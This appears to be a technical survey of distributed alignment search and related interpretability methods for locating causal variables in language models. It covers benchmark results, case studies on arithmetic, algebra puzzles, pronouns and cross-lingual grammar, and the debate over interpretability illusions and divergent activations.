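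Gemma's tokenization may also play a part. Gemma treats every digit as a separate token, which is why Mueller and colleagues left its arithmetic out of their comparison of circuits. For 57+66, it writes 1, then 2, then 3. Without the carry the answer would be 113, so the carry affects only the second digit. Gemma computes that digit at a later position, after writing the first, so a swap inside the prompt can influence it only indirectly. Gemma also gets just 65% of the benchmark's additions right, while Llama gets nearly all of them. But DAS did no better on Llama, which handles two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens, so neither tokenization nor poor arithmetic can be the whole explanation.

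### Adding non-linear steps to DAS

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition that used MIB. Only one team entered the part on locating variables, with two modified versions of DAS. The simpler version passes the rotated features through tanh, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. The other passes them through a small two-layer neural network. The table compares both with ordinary DAS in Llama-3.1 8B, again with the average over layers first and the best layer in brackets. A dash means the team made no entry for that variable.

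| Variable | DAS | DAS with tanh | DAS with a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City's country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Position of right option | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The floor for the facts about cities is 50%, because Mueller and colleagues made half the questions ask about the swapped attribute and half about another one. Full-vector patching averaged between 47% and 53% on them, so it did not separate the attributes at all. For a city's country, ordinary DAS scored only 8 points above the floor, while both new versions scored 20 points above it. The tanh step did not improve results on the carry, which is slight evidence against the idea that the carry is present in a non-linear form. However, tanh is a very limited kind of non-linearity,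 and the team didn't submit the more flexible version.

Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible featurizer can find almost any variable, even ones the model doesn't have. They call for further checks before anyone concludes that the new versions isolate something real. How serious this concern is depends on whether the final swap uses the small network, which Arad and colleagues say is active only during training. If the swap uses the rotation alone, the result is still an ordinary linear subspace, and the improvement comes from a better way of training it. In that case, the gains would show that the standard DAS runs hadn't found the best available subspaces. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly tune the training settings for any of their methods.

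### What each choice costs

Full-vector patching takes the least compute and is the least prone to overfitting, but it separates variables poorly. This is clearest with the facts about cities.

Every other method in MIB needs the causal model's answers for training. Even SAEs and principal components need them, because the mask that selects their features is trained on the same labeled pairs as DAS. So they don't reduce labeling for a researcher who already has a hypothesis, and are more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

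The risk of overfitting grows with the number of values to learn. A mask over Gemma's neurons has 2,304 values. For the position of the right option, DAS learns 16 directions, or about 37,000 values. For the answer letter, it learns 1,152 directions, or about 2.7 million values. On the color questions, it learns these from 300 training examples repeated eight times. The subspaces still worked on held-out questions, but those questions have the same format and also ask about the colors of objects, so a subspace could rely on features of that format and still work on them. Mueller and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples for addition, where pairs are easy to generate. For most natural text, researchers would have to write or check the pairs themselves.

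DAS is also slow because it needs a separate training run for every site. *PLOT* (2026) reduces the number of runs by narrowing down the sites first. It measures how interventions at different sites change the output and compares these effects with those of interventions on the causal model. It then matches variables to sites by optimal transport, which pairs up two collections with the smallest total mismatch. This step needs no gradient descent. DAS then trains only at the sites that match well. On the questions about colors in Gemma, PLOT followed by DAS scored 87.5% in 25 minutes. DAS at all the sites was more accurate but took more than eight hours, roughly 20 times as long.

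In the same experiment, which used only the last token, a mask over principal components scored 85.7% and a mask over SAE features scored 75.6%. Principal components came within two points of the faster version of DAS, although they had been among the weakest choices for this task in MIB. The ranking of the methods that need less compute depends heavily on the details of the test, but DAS came first in both tests.

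## What have these methods found in language models?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have used distributed alignment search to locate where language models represent the parts of an addition, the candidate answers in an algebra puzzle, and grammatical features that work across languages. A search for the carry in addition failed, as one had in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

### Six months after August

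When Llama-3.1 8B is asked which month is six months after August, it could arrive at "February" in at least two ways. Language models represent the months in a circle in their activations, so the model could move six steps around the circle. It could also add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tests these hypotheses on months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

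The researchers trained DAS at the last token, separately for each task. In every layer, they tried one site before and one after the feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own. At layer 18, this block appears to combine the two inputs. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on 512 held-out pairs, with the number of directions in brackets. The vector has 4,096 dimensions.

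| Task | Starting point, before the block | Amount added, before the block | Result, after the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% (8) | 97.5% (8) | 85.2% (8) |
| Weekdays | 98.7% (8) | 98.5% (8) | 98.3% (8) |
| Hours | 94.0% (16) | 95.6% (14) | 94.3% (16) |
| Addition | 61.7% (16) | 63.8% (15) | 96.6% (16) |

A swap with no effect would pass the test for the starting month only about one time in twelve, so 93.4% is far above chance. After the block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points. The lower scores for the two inputs to ordinary addition suggest that the model has begun to mix them by this site.

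On the weekday task, swapping the whole vector at the last token in layer 15 transferred the number of days 81% of the time. Full-vector patching could not isolate the starting day at that token, because the number of days is already there when the starting day arrives, so a swap from then on replaces both.

The DAS scores alone can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because a subspace that held "February" and one that held "14" would both transfer the source's answer from one months question to another. The researchers therefore swapped between tasks, using the result subspaces of both tasks together. If the model computes 14 for the August question, swapping that result into an ordinary addition should make it output 14. The model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and the swap never made a month more likely. Sums of 3 and 15 led to different numbers,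 although both correspond to March. In the other direction, swapping the result of "6+8=" into a months question produced "February". Such swaps worked about as often as the model answers months questions correctly without intervention.

The evidence for weekdays is weaker. The swaps gave consistent results only if Monday counted as 5, and another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers chose these numberings after seeing the results and have no good explanation for them.

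They also used linear probes and found that the model represents the sum on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4 and 14 share a point. The circle of months did not appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum. The researchers then checked which neurons write into the DAS subspace for addition, and found that 28 neurons did most of the computation in layer 18. These are 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's feed-forward block. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping them and zeroing the rest of the block left it at 86%. This experiment supports the DAS result without using a trained swap.

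A model that represents sums on these circles may not need a carry. The point on the circle with period 100 determines the last two digits together, so no separate step has to pass a 1 from the ones to the tens. This could explain why the benchmark found so little sign of a carry in the same model, but the researchers did not test for a carry.

### Looking for a carry in written-out addition

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched for the carry in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. Dalton compared the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, with the final checkpoint, which had also gone through preference training and reinforcement learning. Both checkpoints are post-trained, so the comparison covers only the later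 stages of post-training.

The model added four-digit numbers. The two inputs in each pair differed in the carry into the tens or hundreds column, but changing that carry should alter only one digit of the answer. Dalton trained Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace, on 1,024 pairs. The search covered four layers and two positions, one after the preceding column and one just before the column receiving the carry. For both checkpoints, the best site was at layer 7, just before the column receiving the carry.

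| | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Directions selected, out of 4,096 | 2,137 (52.2%) | 2,102 (51.3%) |
| IIA on 64 held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Other digits left unchanged | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The swap produced the predicted answer on one held-out pair in the first checkpoint and eight in the final model. These figures can't be compared directly with the benchmark's scores for the carry. All of Dalton's pairs require the answer to change, so a swap with no effect scores zero, and the model has to get the whole number right. Even so, replacing half the vector hardly ever had the intended effect. Dalton also tried full-vector patching, screening 31 layers and spans of one, two and eight tokens, but the chosen patch never produced the predicted answer on 64 new pairs.

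The probes were only moderately accurate, although Dalton describes the carry as decodable. At the end of the prompt, they identified the incoming carry 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, accuracy was 57% in the first checkpoint and 61% in the final model. The searches may have failed partly because the tested vectors contained little information about the carry.

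The carry may also be available in more than one place. A model that writes out its reasoning can state a carry in one line and use it in the next. When Dalton blocked attention to the line that used a carry, the answer changed about as often as when Dalton blocked a random line. Blocking the preceding line as well disrupted the final model more than blocking two random lines. If later tokens can attend to a written carry, changing one vector may have little effect even when the model relies on the carry.

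These results are good evidence that a swap cannot easily isolate a carry at the tested sites. As with the benchmark, the carry could be non-linear or missing altogether. It could also be spread over many positions. Running the same search on a variable that the model clearly uses, such as the digit it is about to write, would help separate these possibilities. If that search also failed, the training procedure would be the likely cause.

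### Algebra with letters that change their meaning

DAS has had its clearest success in a much smaller network. For *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on puzzles about groups. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third, such as the hours on a clock under addition. Letters stand for the elements, and their meanings change from one puzzle to the next, so the model has to work out the answer from the equations in the prompt.

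Suppose the prompt contains

$$pf=p,\quad ee=n,\quad ae=f,\quad pp=e,\quad pn=f,$$

and the model must complete $pe=$. The letters in this group are $p$, $e$, $f$, $a$ and $n$. In a group, combining $p$ with two different elements never gives the same result. The equations that begin with $p$ already have the results $p$, $e$ and $f$, which rules out those three letters. By the same rule for the second element, $ee=n$ rules out $n$. The answer must be $a$.

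Todd and colleagues proposed that a language model solves letter puzzles using two variables: the set of letters in the group and the set of letters that the equations rule out. To test the first variable, they built pairs of puzzles in which combining one puzzle's group with the other's excluded letters leaves a single answer. They then trained a subspace on 2,000 pairs, testing sizes from 2 to 32 directions at several sites in the model.

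A subspace of 16 directions in the output of the last attention layer reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 99.9%. The vocabulary also has 16 letters, which suggests roughly one direction per letter. Swaps at most other sites had little effect, and the best subspace just before that attention layer reached only about 70%.

The search for the excluded letters reached an IIA of only about 75%, also with 16 directions. Almost all the failures involved the identity element, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, as $f$ does in $pf=p$. Without these cases, IIA rose to nearly 100%. Removing failures after the fact can make a hypothesis look better than it is, but Todd and colleagues had separate evidence that the model solves these cases differently. One attention head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the identity.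 Moving the activations towards those for identity questions made the model choose one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time, even when neither was correct.

The two subspaces have the same size and come from the same site, but neither works in the other's place. This is evidence that they hold different variables, and that the training procedure did not just find two general ways to change the answer. However, the swaps test each set only through the one letter that remains after exclusion. In separate tests, probes were 91% to 96% accurate at detecting whether a given letter belonged to the group, and 77% to 87% accurate at detecting whether it was excluded.

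### Three ways to choose a pronoun

Ordinary language is harder to divide into separate variables. In the study by Trinley and colleagues, a prompt refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. A model that has linked the technician to the stated pronoun should answer "they". One that repeats the most recent pronoun should answer "she", and one that follows a stereotype about technicians may answer "he".

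The researchers trained Boundless DAS for each of these mechanisms in six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. IIA at the best layer ranged from 60% to 100%, compared with about 33% for a random choice among three pronouns. They do not report the sizes of the subspaces.

Some of the high scores came from inputs on which different mechanisms predict the same pronoun. In Gemma-2 9B, the link between person and pronoun scored 100% on a mixed set of examples but only 52% on a set designed to isolate it. In Qwen2.5 7B, the score rose from 74% on the mixed set to 93% on the isolating set.

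Trinley and colleagues checked whether the subspaces were distinct by freezing each one and testing it on the data for all three mechanisms. In Gemma, the subspace for the most recent pronoun scored 99% on its own data, and 12% and 0% on the other two sets. The other two subspaces were hard to tell apart. In OLMo-2 13B, one scored 54%, 56% and 80% on the three sets, and the other scored 54%, 61% and 82%. The evidence therefore supports two separable mechanisms better than three.

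Trinley and colleagues also report that a formula combining all three mechanisms, fitted to the results of full-vector patching, accounts for 91% to 99.5% of model behavior. These figures are the average similarity between predicted and actual probabilities for the three pronouns, not the share of answers predicted correctly. High scores are easy to get on this measure. A formula with only the link between person and pronoun scored between 70% and 98%, although the researchers concluded that this mechanism contributes little. In OLMo-2 13B, leaving it out improved the fit.

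### Grammar across languages

If a direction represents a grammatical feature, swapping it should also work in sentences it wasn't trained on. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues tested this across 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). They studied subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions in which a word such as "what" stands for a missing object. Not every language appeared in every test, because Chinese verbs, for example, don't mark number.

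For each language, Boguraev and colleagues trained DAS to find one direction at each layer and at several positions in the sentence. They then swapped that direction in other languages. A direction that changes "is" to "are" in English should change "è" to "sono" in Italian. They scored each swap by the change in the odds of the two words, as in CausalGym, so a positive score doesn't always mean the model's answer changed.

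The directions worked across languages, and they worked significantly better than in two control tests. One control replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and the other applied each direction to a different grammatical construction. Most directions also affected grammatical words that had not appeared in training, although the researchers couldn't run this test for pronoun gender.

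Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar for all three constructions and at every position tested, after accounting for differences between models and languages. In the one model with public training data, languages with more data were not consistently better sources of transfer. The languages that shared most with others tended to have grammar similar to the rest of the set, but this comparison covered only 7 to 13 languages.

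A direction that represents "more than one person" could affect verbs in many languages even if each language had its own mechanism for agreement, so shared directions don't necessarily mean shared rules of grammar. The stronger transfer between similar languages is some evidence for a grammatical explanation, but these languages also tend to share more tokens and related words.

### What the successful searches have in common

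The strongest results come from sites where a model is about to use a variable. In Llama, the two inputs to the sum were separable just before the block that combined them, and in the algebra network the two sets were separable just before the answer. Successful subspaces were also small, with 8 to 16 of 4,096 directions in Llama and 16 of 1,024 in the algebra network. Dalton's failed search selected more than 2,000 directions, so a large subspace did not make up for a poor site or a wrong hypothesis.

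These variables also immediately affect one output token, such as a month or a letter. That makes them easier to test than a carry, which has to change one digit while the model writes the others correctly. The successes may therefore reflect which variables are easy to test as much as which ones models use.

The most informative controls used different kinds of examples from the training pairs. Llama's representation of the sum still worked when swapped between tasks, and the grammatical directions still worked in other languages. A subspace that had only fitted the format of its training examples would probably have failed both tests.

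### Predicting whether a model will be right

Locating a causal variable in a model could also help predict when the model will make mistakes. Huang, Tao, Icard, Yang and Potts (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. One of their methods uses swaps to check whether the model computes the expected variable on a new input. The other trains a classifier on the variable's value to predict whether the answer is correct. Both methods were good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones on familiar inputs, and they did better on unfamiliar inputs than methods based on features chosen without regard to their causal role.

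A correct intermediate value doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When Llama gave the wrong month, swapping its intermediate result into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum 63% of the time. Asked for the month twenty months after October, the model could compute 30 but fail to convert it to June. A method that checked only the sum would wrongly predict a correct answer here. Most of the errors occur in this conversion. The model answered every months question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when it was higher.

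Predicting a model's mistakes also requires knowing which variables it uses, which may differ from those in a correct algorithm. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two quantities is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. A correct algorithm would convert both to the same unit. A model could instead weigh two clues, that 110 is larger than 1.2 and that a meter is longer than a centimeter. The first clue favors 110 cm and the second favors 1.2 m, so the model may choose wrongly.

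When Qwen3-4B-Base compared two lengths, the true difference between them explained 69% of the variation in the model's preference on held-out examples. A shortcut formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 82%. For nearly equal lengths, where the model made most of its mistakes, the true difference explained 2% and the shortcut formula explained 76%. Interventions on subspaces for the larger number and larger unit also changed the model's answers more effectively than interventions based on a common unit.

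## Can a swap switch on a pathway the network was not using?

A swap can change the output as predicted even when the network does not normally use the swapped subspace to compute its answer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. It arises when a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) mixes an ignored part with a dormant part. The ignored part varies with the input but does not affect later layers, while the dormant part would affect later layers if it changed but normally stays constant. Swapping either part alone does not change the output, but when a swap is made along the mixed direction, variation in the ignored part shifts the dormant part, which changes the output.

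### A network of three neurons

Their smallest example is a network that returns the number it receives. From the input $x$ it computes three hidden neurons, and from these the output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The input reaches the output through $h_3$. The neuron $h_1$ also holds $x$, but its output weight is zero, so it has no effect. The neuron $h_2$ has an output weight of 2 but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant.

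Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input, and let $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ be the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, which is a distance of $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $d$. Moving the base state that far along $d$ adds $(2, 2, 0)$:

$$h' = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y' = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

| Part swapped | Hidden state | Output |
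|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $d$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The swap along $d$ gives the source's number for every pair of inputs, so $d$ has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, as does $h_3$. But the swap along $d$ leaves $h_3$ at its base value and sets $h_2$ to 2, a value that no input produces. Although $d$ involves only $h_1$ and $h_2$, swapping those two neurons in full has no effect.

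The equal mixture also moves $h_2$ the most. If $d$ makes an angle $\alpha$ with $h_1$, the swap moves $h_2$ by $4\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. A training procedure that rewards a change in the output will therefore favor the equal mixture.

### A misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues expected to find the illusion in a transformer's feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block turns a vector of 768 numbers into 3,072 neuron activations. A matrix $W$ turns these back into 768 numbers, which the block adds to the residual stream. The matrix must therefore ignore at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions. Any direction $v$ among the neurons splits into two parts at right angles,

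$$v = v_{\text{ignored}} + v_{\text{read}}, \qquad W v_{\text{ignored}} = 0.$$

With this split, the researcher can test for an illusion by removing $v_{\text{ignored}}$, rescaling the rest to length 1 and repeating the swap. If there is an illusion, most of the effect should disappear, because $v_{\text{read}}$ is dormant. The researcher can also compare how much the activations vary across inputs along each part. In an illusion, they should vary much more along $v_{\text{ignored}}$.

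Makelov and colleagues applied both tests to indirect object identification (IOI). Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the repeated name's position in the opening pair, and heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 is between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

They trained DAS to find one direction for the position signal among the block's neurons, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. The source prompt reverses the opening names, so "When Mary and John went to the store" becomes "When John and Mary went to the store". The answer to both prompts is "Mary", but transferring only the position signal should make the model answer "John".

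To measure smaller effects as well, they computed how far each swap reduced the model's preference for "Mary". If $D$ is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", the reduction is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{after}}}{D_{\text{before}}}.$$

A reduction of 100% means a tie, and anything higher favors "John". The table gives the average reduction, with IIA in brackets.

| Part swapped | Neurons of the feed-forward block | Residual stream |
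|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% (0%) | 124% (55%) |
| DAS direction | 47% (4%) | 141% (75%) |
| DAS direction without its ignored part | 14% (0.2%) | 128% (63%) |
| Ignored part alone | 0% (0%) | 14% (0.4%) |

In the feed-forward block, patching along the DAS direction removed almost half of the model's preference, while full-vector patching of the same neurons slightly strengthened that preference. Removing the ignored part of the direction reduced its effect by about 70%. The ignored part also distinguished the two name orders much better than the rest of the direction did. The ignored part had length 0.65 and the rest had length 0.75, close to the equal mixture in the three-neuron network.

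Makelov and colleagues accept the direction in the residual stream as sound because it kept most of its effect. However, this test was less strict because every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later component. They instead counted a direction as ignored if three heads known to use the signal do not read it. They therefore looked for other evidence. They calculated which direction most strongly shifts these heads' attention between the two names, and its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that produce the position signal also write to the DAS direction.

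Swapping the accepted direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole residual vector (141% against 124%), so a larger effect from a direction is not enough on its own to show that the swap switched on a dormant pathway. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a general account of when a part has a larger effect than the whole.

Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS with 100 dimensions, in case one was too few to capture a real signal in the block. The reduction rose only to 62% and IIA to 13%, and they judged that the illusion was still present. They then ran DAS on a feed-forward block with random weights and added the change in its output to the real block's output. The resulting direction had a stronger effect than the original one. A random block has learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from the block's place in the network. The block receives the position signal through the residual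 stream, and later heads respond to anything it writes back in the right direction.

Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because all earlier results at a given token position pass through it, so the signal has no route around the swapped vector at that position. By contrast, the signal can bypass a feed-forward block by travelling unchanged in the residual stream, while the block holds a copy that the model does not need.

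### Changing a fact

Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, they trained a direction in a feed-forward block so that swapping it would make the model, for example, complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The swaps often succeeded, but replacing all the block's neurons had almost no effect, as did swapping only the part of the direction that affects the block's output.

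This result bears on a method called ROME, which edits a fact by permanently changing the matrix $W$ to $W + ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors. On an activation vector $h$, the edit adds $(b^\top h)\,a$ to the block's output. A swap along $v$ adds $v^\top(h_s - h_b)\,Wv$. The edit and the swap therefore add the same thing on the base if we choose

$$a = v^\top(h_s - h_b)\,Wv \qquad \text{and} \qquad b^\top h_b = 1.$$

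Every swap of this kind has a matching edit. When Makelov and colleagues replaced swaps with such edits, the model's predictions hardly changed.

They also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction. The match was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the ignored part of the direction, the intervention almost completely failed to make the model state the new fact.

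This may explain the puzzling earlier finding that fact editing works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. An edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. This is fine for editing, which aims to change the model, but a successful edit is not evidence that the layer stored the original fact.

### Two pathways that cancel

Perhaps the three-neuron network has two working pathways in $h_1$ and $h_2$ that always cancel, and the swap along $d$ merely separates them. If we swap along $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the hidden state becomes $(3, -2, 1)$ and the output falls by 4 to $-3$, whereas the swap along $d$ raises it by 4.

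Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network cannot be used to determine whether a swap along $d$ switches on an unused pathway. They rotate its three axes so that $d$ becomes one of them. In the new coordinates, the input reaches the output along $d$, another axis varies without affecting the output, and the third would affect the output but is always zero. The original axes had the same three roles, but different directions filled them.

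Makelov and colleagues consider cancellation less plausible in a language model, because cancelling pathways would have to exist even in a block with random weights, and in almost every block between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The rotation also has no natural counterpart in a transformer, because it would have to mix the neurons of a feed-forward block with the residual stream. They treat these components as meaningful units because earlier studies found that the components do different jobs. But they have no definition of the true explanation, which they would need in order to call a direction an illusion.

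### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all the researchers who introduced DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They take an illusion to be defined as a large gap between the effect of swapping along $v$ and the effect of swapping along $v_{\text{read}}$ alone, and argue that even a perfectly good direction can meet that definition.

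Their example is $h_3$, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the true pathway in the three-neuron network. Its direction splits into

$$(0, 0, 1) = (0, -0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2).$$

The output weights cancel the first vector on the right, since $2 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 = 0$. Swapping along the other vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction $h_3$ has lost 80% of its effect and fails the test.

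The output is 1.8 only if the remaining vector is left at its reduced length of 0.45. Rescaling the vector to length 1 gives an output of 5, so $h_3$ passes, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss even larger. The misleading direction $d$ also passes with rescaling, because the output weights read only one direction, and both $d$ and $h_3$ are reduced to that direction. Without rescaling, $d$ gives 2.6, a smaller loss than for $h_3$. The test therefore cannot identify the right direction in this network, with or without rescaling. It can distinguish directions in GPT-2, where the matrix reads up to 768 dimensions.

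Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a network's inputs can make its activations vary along directions that later layers ignore. A variable spread over many neurons will normally have some component along these directions, and full-vector patching copies that component too. They conclude that such directions are an ordinary part of the geometry of distributed representations.

This argument works against any test that rejects a direction just for having an ignored part. It is weaker against the rescaled test. Suppose a variable moves the activations exactly along $v$, by $c\,v$, and let $r$ be $v_{\text{read}}$ rescaled to length 1. Then $r^\top v$ is the original length of $v_{\text{read}}$ and $Wr$ is $Wv$ divided by that length, so

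$$W r r^\top (c\,v) = c\,Wv.$$

Swapping along $r$ has the same effect on the block's output as swapping along $v$, however large the ignored part is. The effect disappears only if the activations hardly vary along $r$.

Wu and colleagues object that an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4% is a failure to find the variable, not a misleading success. GPT-2 gets about 92% of these prompts right. Wu and colleagues also show that the reduction in the model's preference for one name over the other can be large when its behavior barely changes. If the probability of "Mary" falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and "John" has the rest, the reduction is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure, arguing that several components share the position signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

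When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they again found an IIA of about 4% in the feed-forward block and 70% in the residual stream. IIA was 11% in the stream entering layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads and 69% in the stream leaving the layer. The two groups therefore agree that the heads supply the signal and the feed-forward block does not, so relying on IIA would not have misled a researcher in this case.

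The swaps in the factual recall experiment changed the answers, but Wu and colleagues would not accept that design either. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so the experiment could only support an algorithm that always returns the source's answer. The direction would probably not work for other facts. This is a strong objection to using the experiment as evidence about properly trained DAS, but it does not affect the link to fact editing, since a fact edit also targets a single fact.

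Researchers still disagree about how to interpret a direction that passes end-to-end tests but depends on a dormant part of the network. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported example as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues would say it misrepresents how the network normally computes its answer. The result from the random block supports the second view, because the block's direction changed the output even though the block had never learned the task.

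Huang and Hahn divide activations into subspaces without supervision, and argue that their method largely avoids the problem. They patch the residual stream and choose subspaces that share little information, rather than subspaces with large effects. In the plane of $h_1$ and $h_2$, the coordinates along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both equal $x/\sqrt{2}$. Each determines the other, so their method would not separate the two directions.

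### States the network never produces

The swap along $d$ works by giving $h_2$ a value it never has on a real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study such departures from the normal range of activations, which they call divergence, in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Divergence is hard to avoid when a swap replaces only part of a vector. Suppose the natural states fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin. If the source is $(1, 0)$ and the base is $(0, 1)$, replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disk, 1.41 from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the swapped coordinates contain the result of every possible swap.

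They also measured how far altered states diverge from natural ones in language models, using the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match another set. In Alpaca's price-tag task, the states produced by Boundless DAS were farther from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same was true of sparse autoencoder reconstructions and of states shifted by an average difference between two conditions.

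Some of this divergence is harmless because it does not affect the answer. If the next matrix maps the unnatural part of a state to zero, that part does not change the matrix's output. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of a number, a swap can change its size but not its sign without affecting the answer, even though the new combination of values may never occur naturally.

Divergence is pernicious, in their terms, when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave silent. They construct a network with four inputs, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and three units, each of which is zero when its formula is negative:

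$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than zero. We turn B states into A states by adding the average A state minus the average B state, which is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

| State | Inputs | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
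| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shifted from (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifted from (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states produce the answer A, but one of them does so entirely through $u_3$, which is zero on every natural state. The answer from that shifted state is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognizes A.

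Such a change can also have effects that the experiment does not detect. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, whose score depends on $u_3$ and a signal from the context. When that signal is 0.8, both natural A states still lead to A, but the state shifted through $u_3$ leads to C. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would see the expected answer every time.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. An unusual pathway may not matter if the aim is to control the model, but it would undermine a claim about how the model normally works. Likewise, an ignored difference can be harmless to a claim about a whole layer's output but misleading about the calculations inside that layer.

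### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS loss. For each swap, the causal model specifies the values that the variables should have afterwards. The researcher averages natural states that have these values to obtain a target $h^*$, and training pulls the swapped state $h'$ towards it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h' - h^*\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h', h^*)\right).$$

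The weight $\epsilon$ determines how much closeness counts. In Alpaca's price-tag task, small weights reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

In a small network trained on artificial data, applying a similar loss only within the subspaces for the variables and dropping the DAS loss reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA remained above 99%. The learned subspaces also transferred better to a group of classes left out of training, and across runs, lower divergence was correlated with better transfer.

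The added term penalizes both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues stress that reducing divergence does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The target can also be poor, because an average of natural states may not behave like any of them. In the network with three units, the average of the two A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where all three units are zero, so the network does not answer A.

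### Planting a hidden pathway on purpose

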